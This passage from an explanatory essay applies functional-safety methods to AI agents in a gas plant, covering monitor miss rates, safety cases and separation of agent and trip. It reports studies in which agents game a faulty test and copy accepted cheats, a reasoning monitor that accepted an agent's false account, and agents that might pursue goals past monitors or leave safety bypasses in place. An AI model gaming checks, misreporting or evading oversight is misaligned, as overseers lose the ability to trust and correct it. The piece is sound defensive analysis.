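The fleet would produce that many in three years, but someone has to identify which commands were hazardous. The monitor's log records only those it blocked. Others come to light if they cause visible harm, and many may not, for example because the pressure was low at the time. Staged commands avoid this problem but may be easier to recognise than real ones. An operator would therefore need engineers to examine a random sample of approved commands. At 100 commands an hour per agent, only 1 in 100,000 is hazardous, so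 the sample would have to be very large to contain even a few hazardous commands.

False alarms add to the difficulty. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of safe commands, the fleet has 100 wrongful blocks an hour and less than one correct block. People who review the blocked commands will get used to approving them. Anthropic mentions a similar problem with two of its safeguards, which it does not use in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

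The calculation also assumes that the agent gives up after a block. A tripped plant normally stays shut down until somebody restarts it, but an agent may keep working towards the same goal. If the first block led to three more hazardous proposals, and the monitor's misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would rise from 5% to 18.5%. A block should therefore suspend the task until a person has reviewed it.

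Anthropic tested several monitors on three of its four incidents. Monitors it had recently built to block such actions reliably caught this behaviour, and a safeguard in its programming tool would have blocked two of the three incidents. With so small a sample, even a monitor that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted that description. The agent and its monitor made the same mistake, as a controller and a trip do when they share a faulty transmitter. A monitor in the plant should take the pressure and valve positions directly from the instruments, not from the agent's account of them.

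### Whether agents fail independently

The figure of one harmful action every 20 hours treats the 1,000 agents as independent. If they run on the same model, share records or review each other's work, one mistake can affect many of them.

#### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. The rules forbade agents from writing code to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

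When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. After a single warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not already accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

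A fleet of plant agents might share a log of approved procedures. If the monitor misses a hazardous command, the log lists it as approved, and other agents may copy it. A monitor with fixed weights would probably miss the copies too. If 100 agents copied the command within a day, one miss would lead to 100 harmful actions. The average rate of harmful actions does not show this clustering, although 100 in a day may be more dangerous than 100 over several months.

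Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The effect also depended on the model: Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Hazardous commands could therefore spread in a plant, but the experiments don't establish that they would. The results do rule out estimating a fleet's hazardous proposals by measuring the rate on single agents and multiplying by the size of the fleet.

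An operator can limit the spread by adding a procedure to the shared log only after an engineer or a separate test has confirmed it. Reversing an acceptance later is less effective. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

#### Responsibility that nobody takes

Designers might hope that agents will catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

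With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 points or less. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

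Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but for much less of the gap on the recommender task.

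Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the program. The researchers tested only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

If a plant's designer uses several agents to review hazardous commands, the designer has to measure the miss rate of the whole team, with its actual roles and instructions. Suppose three agents review each command, and each has a miss rate of 5% when working alone. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 8,000, but this can be too low if each agent checks only its own part of the procedure, because all three may overlook an outlet valve that nobody assigned to them.

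Using different models for the agent and the monitor could help. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports an interview in which a telecoms engineer said that separate AI systems should produce the code and the guardrails around it, just as developers should not test their own software. That is sound practice, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate development does not guarantee independent failures, so the designer would still have to measure how often both models misjudge the same command.

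### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable models have begun to publish something like a safety case (an assurance case about safety). An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

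Anthropic divides the corresponding argument in its August 2026 report into numbered claims. They include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The expected harm from known misalignment, meaning known tendencies to act against the developer's intentions, is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has escaped notice is very unlikely.
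- If such misalignment exists, the company is somewhat likely to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

The structure resembles layers of protection in a plant, but the layers are hard to combine because the claims are in words rather than numbers. Even a SIL 1 function has to work on at least 9 demands out of 10, so an assessor would need to know whether "somewhat likely" means 60% or 90%. The layers may also share a cause of failure. A model that recognises evaluations could weaken the evidence about both its abilities and its misalignment.

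Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

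The equivalent in the gas plant would be to call the vessel safe because the compressor is too weak to burst it. That is a legitimate and often good safety argument, but it doesn't show whether the trip works, and it no longer holds once someone installs a stronger compressor. For AI models, the next release may be capable enough to invalidate this kind of argument.

The review was also narrower than a functional safety assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas assessors of an installed shutdown loop can also question staff and inspect the equipment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

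In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. Functional safety had decades to agree on what a PFD means and how to calculate it, but auditors of AI agents do not yet have an equivalent agreed measure.

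A plant owner could not rely on even a much stronger safety case of this kind, because it concerns catastrophes rather than overpressure in a particular vessel. A model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could still close the wrong valve once a month.

### Lessons from critical systems

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that each step in an assurance case should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the evidence is. They acknowledge that this can require additional evidence.

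The argument "The monitor caught 95% of hazardous commands in tests, so it will catch 95% in the plant" does not meet the rule, because it is not deductive. To make it deductive, the developer has to add the premises that the test commands were representative, that the installed monitor is the version tested, that the agent behaves as it did in the tests, and that misses do not spread through a shared log. Each premise needs its own evidence, and the studies above give reasons to doubt the last two.

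In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby compare two strategies. One is to make the AI component itself trustworthy. The other is to trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered. This second strategy starts from the traditional requirement that engineers understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They accept that many guards also need AI to perceive their surroundings, so the two strategies often have to be combined. The gas plant is a favourable case, because a guard against overpressure needs only a pressure transmitter.

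Official guidance for industrial plants also emphasises limits and oversight. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. The risks CISA names include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. Under the guidance, operators should also test AI models continuously and include AI in their incident response plans, according to *Joint Guidance*, a summary by New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NZ.

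Bypasses are a particular concern when an agent schedules maintenance. Operators have to bypass the trip's output during a proof test, and the agent might leave the bypass in place afterwards. Only people should therefore be able to set a bypass, and it should expire automatically.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries released separate guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to the NSA, one of the American agencies involved, the guidance warns that giving agents too many privileges can make a single compromise more damaging. It also strongly recommends restricting agents' access to critical systems, according to the security association ASIS International. The guidance mainly addresses attackers who take control of an agent, but restricting access also limits the harm an agent can do by mistake.

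### Can a failure rate describe a system that pursues goals?

A critic could object that the monitor calculation wrongly treats the 5% miss rate as a fixed property of the monitor. A transmitter corrodes regardless of how anyone tests it, but an agent selects its actions because they serve a goal. If the agent has many possible ways to reach that goal and the monitor blocks most of them, the agent may end up with one that the monitor misses. The rate measured on earlier commands would then be a poor guide to whether the monitor will catch the next one. Security engineers face the same difficulty, since the share of burglars that a lock has stopped in the past does not predict what a determined one will do.

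The evidence partly supports this objection. In the September assessment, Anthropic found that the models kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents therefore show that pursuing a goal can lead to failures, but not that agents chose actions because a monitor would miss them.

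A rate also describes such failures too coarsely. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for how deceptive it was. A plant could record its agents' hazardous proposals in the same way. Ten honest mistakes about a valve and ten deliberate attempts to exceed a limit give the same rate, but the deliberate attempts are a much stronger reason to withdraw the agent.

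However, an operator can limit an agent's authority without knowing why it fails. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". In the gas plant, the box is the conventional pressure trip. Suppose the complete trip loop has one dangerous failure per million hours and a yearly proof test, which gives the PFD of 0.0044 used earlier. With the monitor in place, the agent causes about 0.44 demands on the trip a year, so the trip fails to stop an overpressure about once in 520 years.

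Suppose the objection is right and the monitor stops nothing. The agent could then drive up the pressure every day, but an unchecked overpressure can occur only after the trip loop has failed, and the first one would reveal the failure. If the operators then stop the plant and repair the loop, unchecked overpressures cannot happen more often than the loop's dangerous failures, which occur about once in 114 years. This limit does not depend on the agent's goals, but it does assume that the trip can act fast enough and that frequent use does not wear out the valve.

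The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot alter the trip, so the separation between agent and trip is part of the safety claim. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. That supports limiting an agent's authority, but such limits can fail, as they did here when everyone involved wrongly thought the isolation was in place.

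Operators therefore need to test the separation as they test a valve. Suppose network changes accidentally give the agent access to the trip once in five years on average. The access would be open about 10% of the time with a yearly check and about 0.8% of the time with a monthly one. A trip without any network connection avoids the problem, but a technician has to visit it to change its settings.

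Safety shutdown functions do not protect against every hazard. If the agent schedules a repair on a pipe that still contains gas, a pressure trip does not protect the crew. Maintenance crews already guard against this by locking the isolation valves by hand and keeping the key. That protection works with an agent too, as long as the agent cannot open the valves remotely or tell the crew that the lock is unnecessary.
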